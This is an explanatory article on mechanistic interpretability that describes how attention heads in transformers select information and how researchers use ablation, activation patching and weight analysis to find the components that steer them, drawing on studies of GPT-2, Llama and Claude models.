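# Modular Control of Attention in Neural Networks: Finding and Switching Off the Parts That Direct It

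## Attention, selection and what a controlling part would be

In machine learning, attention is a mechanism that lets some of a neural network's inputs or internal signals influence later computation more than others. The best-known form is used in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Small units in the transformer, called attention heads, weigh the earlier words of a text and copy information from them. Networks of other designs select information through other mechanisms, and "attention-like selection" is the wider term for any process with this effect.

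Modular control is the hypothesis that what an attention head attends to on a given input is determined by a small set of parts that researchers can locate, that are necessary and sufficient for the selection, and that do little else. The selection may instead involve nearly every component, in which case removing it would also damage much else in the network. The question has some practical importance because model editing and some safety interventions assume that circuits are modular, as Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* A circuit is a subset of components and connections that someone claims carries out a behaviour.

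### How an attention head selects

A transformer language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. This vector is called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself. Each layer reads it by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, and writes to it by adding a result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one component adds stays there for every later component to read, unless one of them deletes it. An attention head in an early layer can therefore affect a head twenty layers later without relying on the layers in between.

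Layers come in two types. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and each contains several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, which was built for translation. Each of its attention layers had 8 heads, and each head worked with vectors of 64 numbers, while the stream's vectors had 512.

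A head applies three learned matrices to the stream at each position and so obtains three shorter vectors. The query encodes what would count as a match for the position doing the reading. The key encodes what a position offers for matching, and the value holds what the head will copy from that position if it matches. With i for the reading position and j for a position it might read, the arithmetic runs:

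score(i, j) = (query of i · key of j) / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ exp(score(i, m)), summing over every position m that i may read

output(i) = W_O × Σ weight(i, j) × value(j), summing over j

The dot in the first line stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because long vectors give large dot products. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, and they suspected that very large scores would leave the softmax in the second line with almost no gradient for training. The softmax makes every attention weight positive and makes the weights at one reading position sum to one. The third line blends the values in those proportions, and the output matrix W_O maps the blend back into the residual stream.

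A model that generates text from left to right must not attend to later tokens, so its designers set the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. This mask is a crude controller of attention, fixed in advance and the same for every text. A learned controller would do something similar, but by degrees and differently for each input.

The query and key matrices matter only through their product, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices matter only through their product, which determines what the head copies and how it writes the result. Elhage and colleagues stress that attending and copying are separable, as illustrated by a quirk they found in one-layer models. Suppose a head's query-key product makes both "in" and "at" attend to an earlier "keep", and its value-output product makes "mind" and "bay" likelier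 whenever the head attends to "keep". The head then helps predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because what it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on which word is attending.

### Selector, controller and gate

Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 2 and 0. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12, and the head copies mostly from the first position. Now suppose a component in an earlier layer adds a vector to the residual stream at the reading position. Through the head's query matrix, this vector changes the query, which lowers the first score by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The scores are now −1 and 0, and the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The head now copies mostly from the second position, although its own matrices have not changed.

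The second position's weight rose even though its score didn't change, because the weights always sum to 1. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so if the component had lowered both scores by 3, the weights would have stayed at 0.88 and 0.12. A component can therefore write strongly into a head's query without changing where the head attends.

The head in this example is the selecting head, because its attention weights carry out the selection. The earlier component is the controlling component. It might never attend to either position, and what it writes might never reach the output as content.

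A gate multiplies the head's output by a number from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). With a gate of 0.5 and the original weights, the head outputs 0.44 of the first value and 0.06 of the second, half the ungated amounts. Because the gate scales both values equally, no setting can make the second position contribute more than the first. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a pruning method that works this way, with a trainable on/off mask for each head and a penalty that pushes the model to rely on fewer heads. Where the gate's setting depends on the input, the part that computes it is also a controlling component, since it determines whether the selection has any effect.

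Removing the steering component and shutting the gate may ruin the same answer, but an experimenter can tell them apart by checking the attention weights. Removing the steering component returns the weights to 0.88 and 0.12, while shutting the gate leaves them at 0.27 and 0.73.

### How one head feeds another

A later head reads the residual stream through its query, key and value matrices, and an earlier head's output can enter through any of them. This is called composition, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives compact definitions.

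In query composition, the earlier head's output passes through the later head's query matrix and changes what the later head attends to from that position. The worked example is of this type. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe another example in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, where some heads write into the queries of other heads and make them attend less to a repeated name.

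In key composition, the earlier output passes through the key matrix and changes how a position matches incoming queries. This change applies at the position being read, so it affects every later position that might read it. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that has occurred before, are the standard example. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", where the likely continuation is "athan". An earlier head has recorded, at the position of the first "athan", that "N" came just before it. The induction head's query at the second "N" matches this record, so the head attends to "athan" and copies it.

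Value composition changes what a head copies but not its attention weights. A part that feeds only another head's values is therefore not a controlling part, even if removing it badly damages the behaviour. Two heads composed this way behave like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head.

A network can also perform a selection without one head directing another. Adhikari trained tiny transformers without MLPs on six-token sequences in which one of two names appears twice and the model has to predict the other. A single layer with one head only learned to give each name a probability of about 0.5. A single layer with two heads solved the task perfectly. One head wrote the sum of both names, the other wrote mainly the right name minus the wrong one, and adding the two outputs roughly cancelled the wrong name. With only one layer, the model has no earlier head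 that could direct either of them. A two-layer model with one head per layer did combine information across layers, mainly through queries and keys. Good performance on a selection task is therefore not evidence that a controlling component exists, because whether one exists depends on which solution training happened to reach.

Selection can also occur without queries or keys. In a convolutional vision network, a signal may multiply the responses of every unit tuned to a given feature, such as red or vertical edges, so that the feature counts for more in all later layers wherever it appears in the image. This is called feature gain, and it acts as a gate on features. Mixture-of-experts models select among their own parts. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) explains that they activate only a subset of their parameters, the experts, for any given input, and that individual experts develop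 preferences for particular tasks or domains. A router scores the experts and passes the input to the highest-scoring few. The router is a controlling component built into the design, so nobody has to search for it, though it may still be unclear what it has learned to sort by.

### Five tests of modular control

The hypothesis makes five claims, and a network can satisfy some of them and fail the rest.

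In practice, the first step is localisation, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define as finding which parts matter for a chosen behaviour, leaving aside what those parts compute. The part need not be a head or a neuron. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that modules can lie in subspaces that span many units, so that each unit looks mixed even though the underlying organisation is clean. Different search methods should also find the same part, but this is hard to achieve. Li and Subramani extracted circuits with two automated methods and measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number found in either circuit. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks overlapped by only 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

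A part is necessary if the selection fails without it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which deals with verb agreement, applies a strict version of this test, in which removing the component must reduce the model's preference for the right verb form to near zero. Since removing almost anything does some harm, Li and Subramani also remove a random set of the same size and mix of component types, and count only the damage beyond what this causes.

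A part is sufficient if its signal, moved into a different context, brings the selection with it. In the agreement work, this means swapping a component's signal between two sentences that differ in one respect and seeing the verb change to match. A part can be necessary without being sufficient, as Quirke (2026) found in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, which tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model. Switching off five chosen heads lowered performance by 1.875 nats (units of log-probability) on sums with clock times, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of problem. Restoring the leading head's own signal over the prompt reversed 82% of the ablation damage. Yet moving that signal from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt did not make the model add. It raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, less than the 1.338 from a control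 patch taken from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target. The head evidently carried broad information about the prompt rather than a switch for addition. Quirke confines the result to the heads and settings tested. The transfer procedure could detect some transferable signals, since it recovered function vectors, internal states already known to carry a task into an underspecified prompt.

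A controlling part is specific if it does little besides direct this one selection. Neuroscientists use a strict standard for specificity called double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Language-model circuits can fall far short of this standard. Across six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. With their other search method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits all contained largely the same MLP blocks. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but hardly any neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. The median share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's common circuit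 was 3.9%, compared with 88.6% for circuits of heads and MLP blocks. These circuits are for whole tasks. A component that steers a single head might be more specific, or it might equally be another general-purpose part that every task needs.

Finally, stability requires a part to keep its role when other parts change. Kadem and Zheng note that a common framework for judging explanations assumes independence, so that removing one component has the same effect whatever else is present. This assumption often fails because heads interact through the residual stream. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect, but removing both has a large effect. Later components may also partly compensate for a removed one (self-repair).

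"Small" in the hypothesis is a matter of degree. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer getting 80% of performance from 1% of the components to getting 90% from 10%. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) includes minimality among its three criteria for a circuit. It suggests comparing a candidate with random circuits and requiring it to beat, for example, 90% of them.

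### The interventions

Researchers test these claims by replacing a component's signal during the computation, and the result depends on the replacement. Suppose the controlling component in the worked example lowers the first score by 3 on the current input, by 1.5 on average over many inputs, and by 1 on one other input. The head's weights are then as follows.

| Intervention on the controlling component | Scores | Attention weights |
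|---|---|---|
| None | −1 and 0 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Zero ablation | 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 and 0 | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| Resample ablation | 1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Scaling by 2 | −4 and 0 | 0.02 and 0.98 |

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero to test whether the component is necessary. But zero is an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method and suspected that later components rely on the component's average output as a constant.

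Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs, and also tests whether the component is necessary. It removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which a name occurs twice. Averaging over those sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated, since this was true of all of them, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

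Resample ablation puts in the value from a different input, and addresses necessity for whatever distinguishes the two inputs.

Activation patching is the general operation of replacing an internal value with the one it takes on another input, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, classes all ablations as forms of it. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. An experimenter runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". The experimenter then repeats the Colosseum run with one internal value replaced by the corresponding saved value. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the saved value was enough to cause the shift, so patching in this direction tests sufficiency. Repeating the patch across all layers and positions shows where in the model such values are.

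Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions of patching denoising and noising. Denoising puts a value from the normal run into an altered one to see what restores the behaviour, and noising does the reverse to see what breaks it. They warn against treating the two as symmetric. If a component C works only when A and B are both intact, noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so both show up. Denoising either one alone restores nothing, because the other is still corrupt. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss a controlling component that depends on another or has a backup.

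Path patching sends a replaced value to only one chosen destination, which helps locate a connection. For the control of attention, the natural destination is a later head's query or key. The experimenter feeds the altered output of an earlier head into that calculation alone, and every other component that takes input from the residual stream gets the original. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend this to sets of paths. They feed values from a different input into every path that a hypothesis treats as unimportant, then measure the share of the effect that the remaining paths explain. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the simple account of induction heads explained 28.2% of the effect. Adding routes through first-layer heads that mostly read a token's own position raised this to 48.6%, so about half the effect of even this well-known mechanism ran through connections outside the hypothesis.

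Scaling multiplies a component's output by a chosen factor. Factors below one test whether the component is necessary, and factors above one test whether it is sufficient. Scaling also shows whether the component's influence is gradual. In the worked example, a factor of α gives the first position a score of 2 − 3α, and the two weights are equal at α = 2/3. Scaling the selecting head's own output amounts to gating it.

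To test specificity, an experimenter has to repeat the intervention on other selections and check that it has no effect on them. To test stability, the experimenter has to repeat it after changing other components and check that its effect is the same as before.

For most purposes, Heimersheim and Nanda favor measuring the difference between the logits, the model's raw scores, for the right and wrong next word. To find out what controls an attention head, they suggest instead measuring how much attention the head gives to a particular position, and patching earlier components to see which ones change that amount.

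## Tracing experiments that find the heads steering another head

The best-known case of some heads steering others dates from 2022, when Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, which makes it much smaller than current models. Over 100,000 such sentences, it scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, and by 3.56 logits on average.

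### The search through GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the prediction with the contribution it makes on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. If this shrank the gap between the two names' scores, the head had been helping. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out. On average they put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its score (the correlation was above 0.81).

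To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the internal representation of each name token through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that token. The same name was among the five most likely next tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These name-mover heads, as Wang and colleagues call them, are the selecting heads in this circuit. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of whatever name they attend to.

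Why do the name movers attend to "Mary"? An earlier head could influence them through their values, keys or queries. The values don't explain it, since the name movers seem to copy whatever they attend to. The keys are unlikely too: "Mary" comes early in the sentence, and no position can read later ones, so its key cannot reflect the fact that "John" comes up again. That left the queries at the last word. Wang and colleagues tested every earlier head's effect on them with path patching, which takes four runs of the model:

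1. Run the altered sentence, with three unrelated names, and store every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence and store the same.
3. Run the original again with each head fixed at its stored output, except the head under test, which gets its output from the altered sentence. Record the queries that the name movers would now compute.
4. Run the original a last time with those queries in place, let everything after them proceed normally, and measure the gap between the two names.

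Fixing the other heads in the third run prevents the head under test from affecting the name movers through them. It can still affect the name movers through MLPs, because the procedure recomputes the MLPs.

Four heads, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8, clearly narrowed the gap between the names when patched this way. Wang and colleagues then patched all four into the name movers' queries at once, and the name movers' attention moved off "Mary" and back onto the first "John". They called the four "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for subject. These heads count as controlling components because changing their signal moved the name movers' attention. The smaller gap alone could have had other causes.

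### What the inhibition heads read and write

The S-inhibition heads attend from the last word to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Their output there could steer the name movers away from a particular name (a token signal) or a particular place in the sentence (a position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues built sentences that change one signal and keep the other. For example, swapping "Mary" and the first "John" inverts the position signal but keeps the repeated name the same. They then inserted the four heads' outputs from these sentences into the original run and measured the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

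| Token signal | Position signal kept | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer "John". The six results fit a simple sum fairly well:

gap ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here position is 1 or −1, and token is 1 when the signal is kept, 0 when it is unrelated and −1 when it is inverted. The average error is 7% of the original gap. With both signals inverted, the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it about as confidently as they copied "Mary" before. Replacing the output of four heads therefore redirects the selection to the other name, which is much stronger evidence of control than merely breaking the selection. The position signal also seems to be relative, because adding text before the sentence changed the gap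 only from 3.56 to 3.57.

The inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but output information about the position of the first, so they must get this information from somewhere else. Path patching into their values identified four earlier heads, two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, that attend from the second "John" to the first one or to the word just after it. Replacing these four heads' outputs with those from sentences with an altered position signal narrowed the gap at least 88% as much as doing the same to the inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

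The inhibition heads therefore pass on a pointer that other heads have computed. The four earlier heads act mainly through the inhibition heads' values, which carry their signal into the name movers' queries and help steer them. The two duplicate-token heads also affect the inhibition heads' keys, which influence where those heads attend, but their effect on the answer through the keys is reversed. Counting only the route through the values, the controller is a chain of eight heads, or ten with the two previous-token heads that the induction heads rely on. The middle of the chain is less clear than the start, because Wang and colleagues say they do not understand the inhibition heads' attention patterns and found no head with a significant direct effect on those heads' queries.

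### Whether the same heads steer other selections

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the search in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model in the same family. They found the same classes of head, including three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. They then ran the search on a second task. Each prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. After one solved example, GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours but is right only 49.6% of the time.

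The two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads, or 78%, which Merullo and colleagues take as evidence that the model has general-purpose parts. The other seven heads matter more for the control of attention. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover are important only in the names task. In the colours task, three "content gatherer" heads take their place. These attend to the question and write the object it asks about into the mover heads' queries. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, roughly chance among three colours, while blocking randomly chosen heads left it at 49.9%. GPT-2 Medium thus uses the same heads in both tasks to detect a repetition and copy the answer, but not to steer the copying.

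The inhibition heads are still active in the colours task, but they spread their attention over all the colour words. Their output slightly hurts performance, since replacing it with their output from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes. Correcting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and correcting only the negative mover gave 78.1%. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, as expected from the names circuit.

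To get those figures, the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong so that they could direct attention to them, which gave the model much of the answer. The result shows that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works for colours as well as names, but not that the unaltered model uses it for colours. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns isn't ready when the inhibition heads run. A larger model might be able to identify the object first and then inhibit the wrong colours.

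Less similar tasks share fewer components. For prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits must be above 32, Merullo and colleagues found a circuit of 18 components that relies mostly on MLPs. Three of the 18, all induction heads, also belonged to the names circuit.

Steering may not be the natural solution to the names task, since Adhikari's one-layer model solved a symbolic version without it. In his two-layer model, subtracting the first head's output from the input to the second head's query matrix lowered accuracy by about 100%. Subtracting it from the value input lowered accuracy by 93%, and from the key input by 27%. What the second head copies therefore seems to matter nearly as much as where it attends, despite the abstract's emphasis on queries and keys. Adhikari's explanation for the link between the two heads is that training may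 find a composed solution more easily than two separate ones. Training covered all 60 possible sequences, so the models' perfect scores don't measure how well they handle unseen names.

### Features that set attention scores

A whole head may be too coarse a unit, since its output can carry several signals at once. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) instead worked with features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Researchers find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs the stream from a few active directions at a time.

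Their method uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ a_m × b_n × (f_m · W f_n) + terms containing a bias or an error

Here a_m is the strength of feature m at the reading position, and b_n is the strength of feature n at the position the head might read. The features' directions are f_m and f_n, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Sorting the terms by size ranks the feature pairs by how much they raise or lower the head's attention to a position.

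Kamath and colleagues tested several of these explanations by intervening on the features. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" forward had high attention scores partly because of the aunt-or-uncle feature on that token. When the researchers removed this feature only from the input to those heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

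In another prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, yes or no. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they clashed. The experimenters weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side. Attention fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer flipped from yes to no. Amplifying the output of even one such head could flip the answer. The same heads also seemed to distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones, since their attention differed in the expected way between 18+5=23 and 18+6=23.

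These interventions get closer to the controlling signal than patching a head's whole output, because they change one part of the score. But each was tested on only a handful of prompts, and Kamath and colleagues don't report how much of the scores the error terms account for overall. In a multiple-choice example, they showed that the heads attend to the option carrying a "correct answer" feature, but error terms hid much of how the model had computed that feature. The method also explains the score of one position at a time, whereas attention weights depend on how the scores of all positions compare. Finding the features that lower a competing position's score still takes manual inspection.

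*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. This makes it possible to attribute part of each attention score to known features and measure how much remains unexplained. One of its test cases is a type of head whose query encodes a search criterion.

### Filter heads

When Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, is asked to find the fruit in the list "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", certain heads in its middle layers attend from the last token to "Peach". In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked whether the query at the last token contains the criterion "is a fruit" in a reusable form. They saved the query and inserted it while the model processed a different list with a different request, such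 as finding a vehicle. If the query contains the criterion, the model should name the fruit in the second list.

Inserting a single head's query usually had too little effect because other heads counteracted the change. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a mask to select a small set of heads whose queries, inserted together, would redirect the answer. The mask selected 79 heads for this task, under 2% of the total. Inserting their queries made the model choose the predicted item 86.3% of the time, while inserting queries from the same number of random heads never did. Heads found using object categories also worked for people's professions (83.6%), but less well for landmarks by country (57.6%) and people by nationality (50.4%). They worked only 4.1% of the time for rhyming words, so the heads seem to filter by meaning, not sound.

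Two further tests support the idea that the query holds a criterion and the keys hold the items' properties. When the saved query came from a list with no fruit in it, the success rate was still 80%, so the query cannot simply encode the earlier answer. When Sharma and colleagues also swapped the keys of two items, the model picked the item given the fruit's key in 432 of 552 cases.

The model also needs these heads. Forcing their attention onto the first token of the prompt, so that they could carry nothing forward from the list, cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5% on examples the model had previously got right. Doing the same to random heads left accuracy at 99.6%. A similar ablation of the heads found for counting tasks still left accuracy at 89.8%, so the model must have another way to count.

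Putting the question before the list changes the mechanism. Llama answers correctly 99.3% of the time in both orders, but transplanting the query has almost no effect when the question comes first. The model can then check each item as it reads and store a "match" flag in that item's representation. To test this, Sharma and colleagues replaced the items' representations with ones from neutral text, which removes any flag. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first and only to 96.1% when it came last. A controller found with one word order may therefore have little effect with the other, even though the task and the model are the same.

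Filter heads are selecting heads, and the experiment treats their query as the control signal. It inserts that query directly, so it does not show which earlier components produced the query. Wang and colleagues could trace the chain back through several layers in GPT-2 small, but this experiment covers only one set of heads.

### Lookbacks

A query may also hold a reference to something earlier in the text. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested models on short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. They mainly used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with further tests on a 405-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

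In the proposed mechanism, the model copies a piece of reference information, such as "the first drink", to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the content it refers to, and the other, the pointer, goes to a later token. When a head's query reads the pointer and its key reads the address, the two match, and the head fetches the content. This process, called a lookback, happens twice in sequence. The first lookback finds which drink belongs with the character and container in the question, and the second fetches the word for that drink.

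In the test of the second lookback, a pointer would produce an answer that neither prompt gives by itself. Suppose the answer to the original story is "coffee", its second drink, and the answer to another story is "tea", its first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final token of the other story into the original. The output should be "tea" if the residual stream already held the word, but "beer", the original story's first drink, if it held a pointer to the first drink. Patching at any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer". Patching beyond layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases, so the model seems to use the pointer to retrieve the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

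In a similar test of the first lookback, swapping the references stored with the two drinks in layers 33 to 38 redirected the model to the other drink, as predicted. For the second lookback, replacing only a learned subspace gave the same results as replacing the whole vector. This helps address the concern that patching a subspace can create an effect the model doesn't normally have.

This is strong evidence about what the control signal contains and where it is located. It is weaker evidence about which parts are in control, because the interventions act on the residual stream at a token, and every earlier component has contributed to that stream. The model also answered all 80 cases correctly, so they give little evidence about what goes wrong when it fails.

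### How far the evidence meets the five tests

Localisation has worked best when the unit was a head. Searches in two sizes of GPT-2 found inhibition heads in the middle layers, though Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium had suggested a more complicated mechanism, in which some of the heads that drive the output attend to neither name. In larger models, searches have usually located a signal spread over dozens of heads.

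The four inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are necessary inside the circuit that contains them. When Wang and colleagues kept their 26 circuit heads and mean-ablated all the others, the model retained 87% of the logit gap between the names, or about 3.1. Removing the inhibition heads from that circuit left a gap of 0.24. Keeping just one of the four left a gap between 0.43 and 1.01, so the heads work jointly. The circuit also depends on MLPs, which the researchers left intact in their search. Without any MLP after the first layer, the gap was −1.1, and nobody has worked out how much of the steering passes through them.

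Sufficiency is the best supported of the five. In GPT-2 small and two Llama models, moving a signal from one prompt to another redirected the selection to the item the hypothesis had predicted. But the two prompts usually came from the same family. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, and Prakash and colleagues used a fixed story format. The filter queries transferred most widely, working across list formats, languages and categories.

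There is little evidence about how specific these heads' roles are. Wang and colleagues characterised the inhibition heads only on this family of sentences, and the heads' noisy signal in the colours task suggests that they are also active where they don't help. Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels describe each head's role on one prompt, and they don't expect the heads to play only those roles on other text. A 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also notes that a head can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a narrow dataset, and it introduces HeadVis, a tool for examining heads on both.

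The results on stability are mixed even within the names task. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model avoids repeated names, repeating the correct name should confuse it. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model preferred the wrong name, "John", 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. The prediction was correct, but the inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern the original analysis didn't cover.

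Wang and colleagues found a larger difference between the circuit and the full model when they searched for other sets of heads whose removal would affect the two differently. For some sets, the results differed by up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original gap between the names. Most of these sets mixed heads of several types, and the researchers could not interpret them. The circuit already includes eight backup heads, which take over when the name movers are removed, so the full model must differ from it in some other way. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have backup heads too. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of its heads to stop it repeating "Sally", but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of all the others.

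## What the weights alone reveal about channels between heads

A tracing experiment starts from a behaviour and a set of prompts, so it can only find controlling components that are active on those prompts. Researchers can also search the weights, which are the same for every prompt, without running the model. They can look for an earlier head that writes in directions a later head's queries read, because such a head could steer the later one.

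### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed a measure of this match in 2021, called the composition score:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

W is the product of the earlier head's value and output matrices, through which that head writes to the residual stream. R is the matrix through which the later head reads: its value-output product for value composition, its query-key product for key composition, and the transpose of the query-key product for query composition. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one can write, and it cannot exceed 1.

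The score is easier to picture after breaking each matrix into simpler parts. Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which reads one direction, writes one direction and has a strength, its singular value. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pieces. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows what the score adds up (this is a different Wang from the one who traced the names circuit):

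C² = Σ p_k × q_m × cos²(angle between directions k and m)

Here p_k is the share of the reader's squared strength in its kth input direction, and q_m is the share of the writer's squared strength in its mth output direction. The score is high only if the writer's strength is concentrated in directions where the reader is also strong. If the two sets of directions were randomly oriented relative to each other, C² would average exactly 1/d, where d is the number of entries in a residual stream vector. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so the chance level of C is about 0.036.

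The score worked on the toy models Elhage and colleagues designed it for, but not on larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied it to GPT-2 small and found that pairs of heads that interact in the names circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

The formula suggests why. Suppose two heads each spread their strength equally over 64 directions, and one of the writer's directions exactly matches one of the reader's. The match adds 1/64 × 1/64 = 1/4,096 to C², less than a fifth of the chance level of 1/768. Scores for trained heads commonly differ from chance by more than that, so the match won't stand out. If we drop the writer's other 63 pieces and score only the matching one, its share of the writer's strength is 1, so C² is 1/64, or twelve times the chance level.

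### One-dimensional channels in GPT-2 small

When Merullo and colleagues scored the pieces one at a time in this way, the known connections became much clearer. When they measured query composition with a name-mover head in layer 9, one piece of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the average for that inhibition head's pieces. The other inhibition heads also had one or two dominant pieces. A duplicate-token head had two dominant pieces that fed the inhibition heads' values.

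To test whether these channels matter, the researchers zeroed single pieces and measured an inhibition score, defined as the mover head's attention to the right name ("Mary") minus its attention to the first "John". Zeroing the best-matched piece of one inhibition head usually lowered this score by 7 to 14%, though it made little difference for a head in layer 7. When they kept only the best-matched piece in each of the four inhibition heads, the score fell from about 0.7 to about 0.3. Keeping the piece with the largest singular value instead left a score of 0.04, so the direction in which a head can write most strongly is evidently not the one that steers the mover head.

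A one-dimensional channel carries a single number, so an experimenter can set it directly. Merullo and colleagues took 200 sentences, half with the right name first and half with it second, and replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of the direction its channel writes. Scaling the direction one way made the mover head attend less to the first name, and scaling it the other way made it attend less to the second, whichever name was correct. The replacement came from the weights and did not depend on the sentence. Directions from random heads, and from other pieces of known heads, did not have this effect. The channel therefore seems to carry a position, which agrees with the earlier tracing results.

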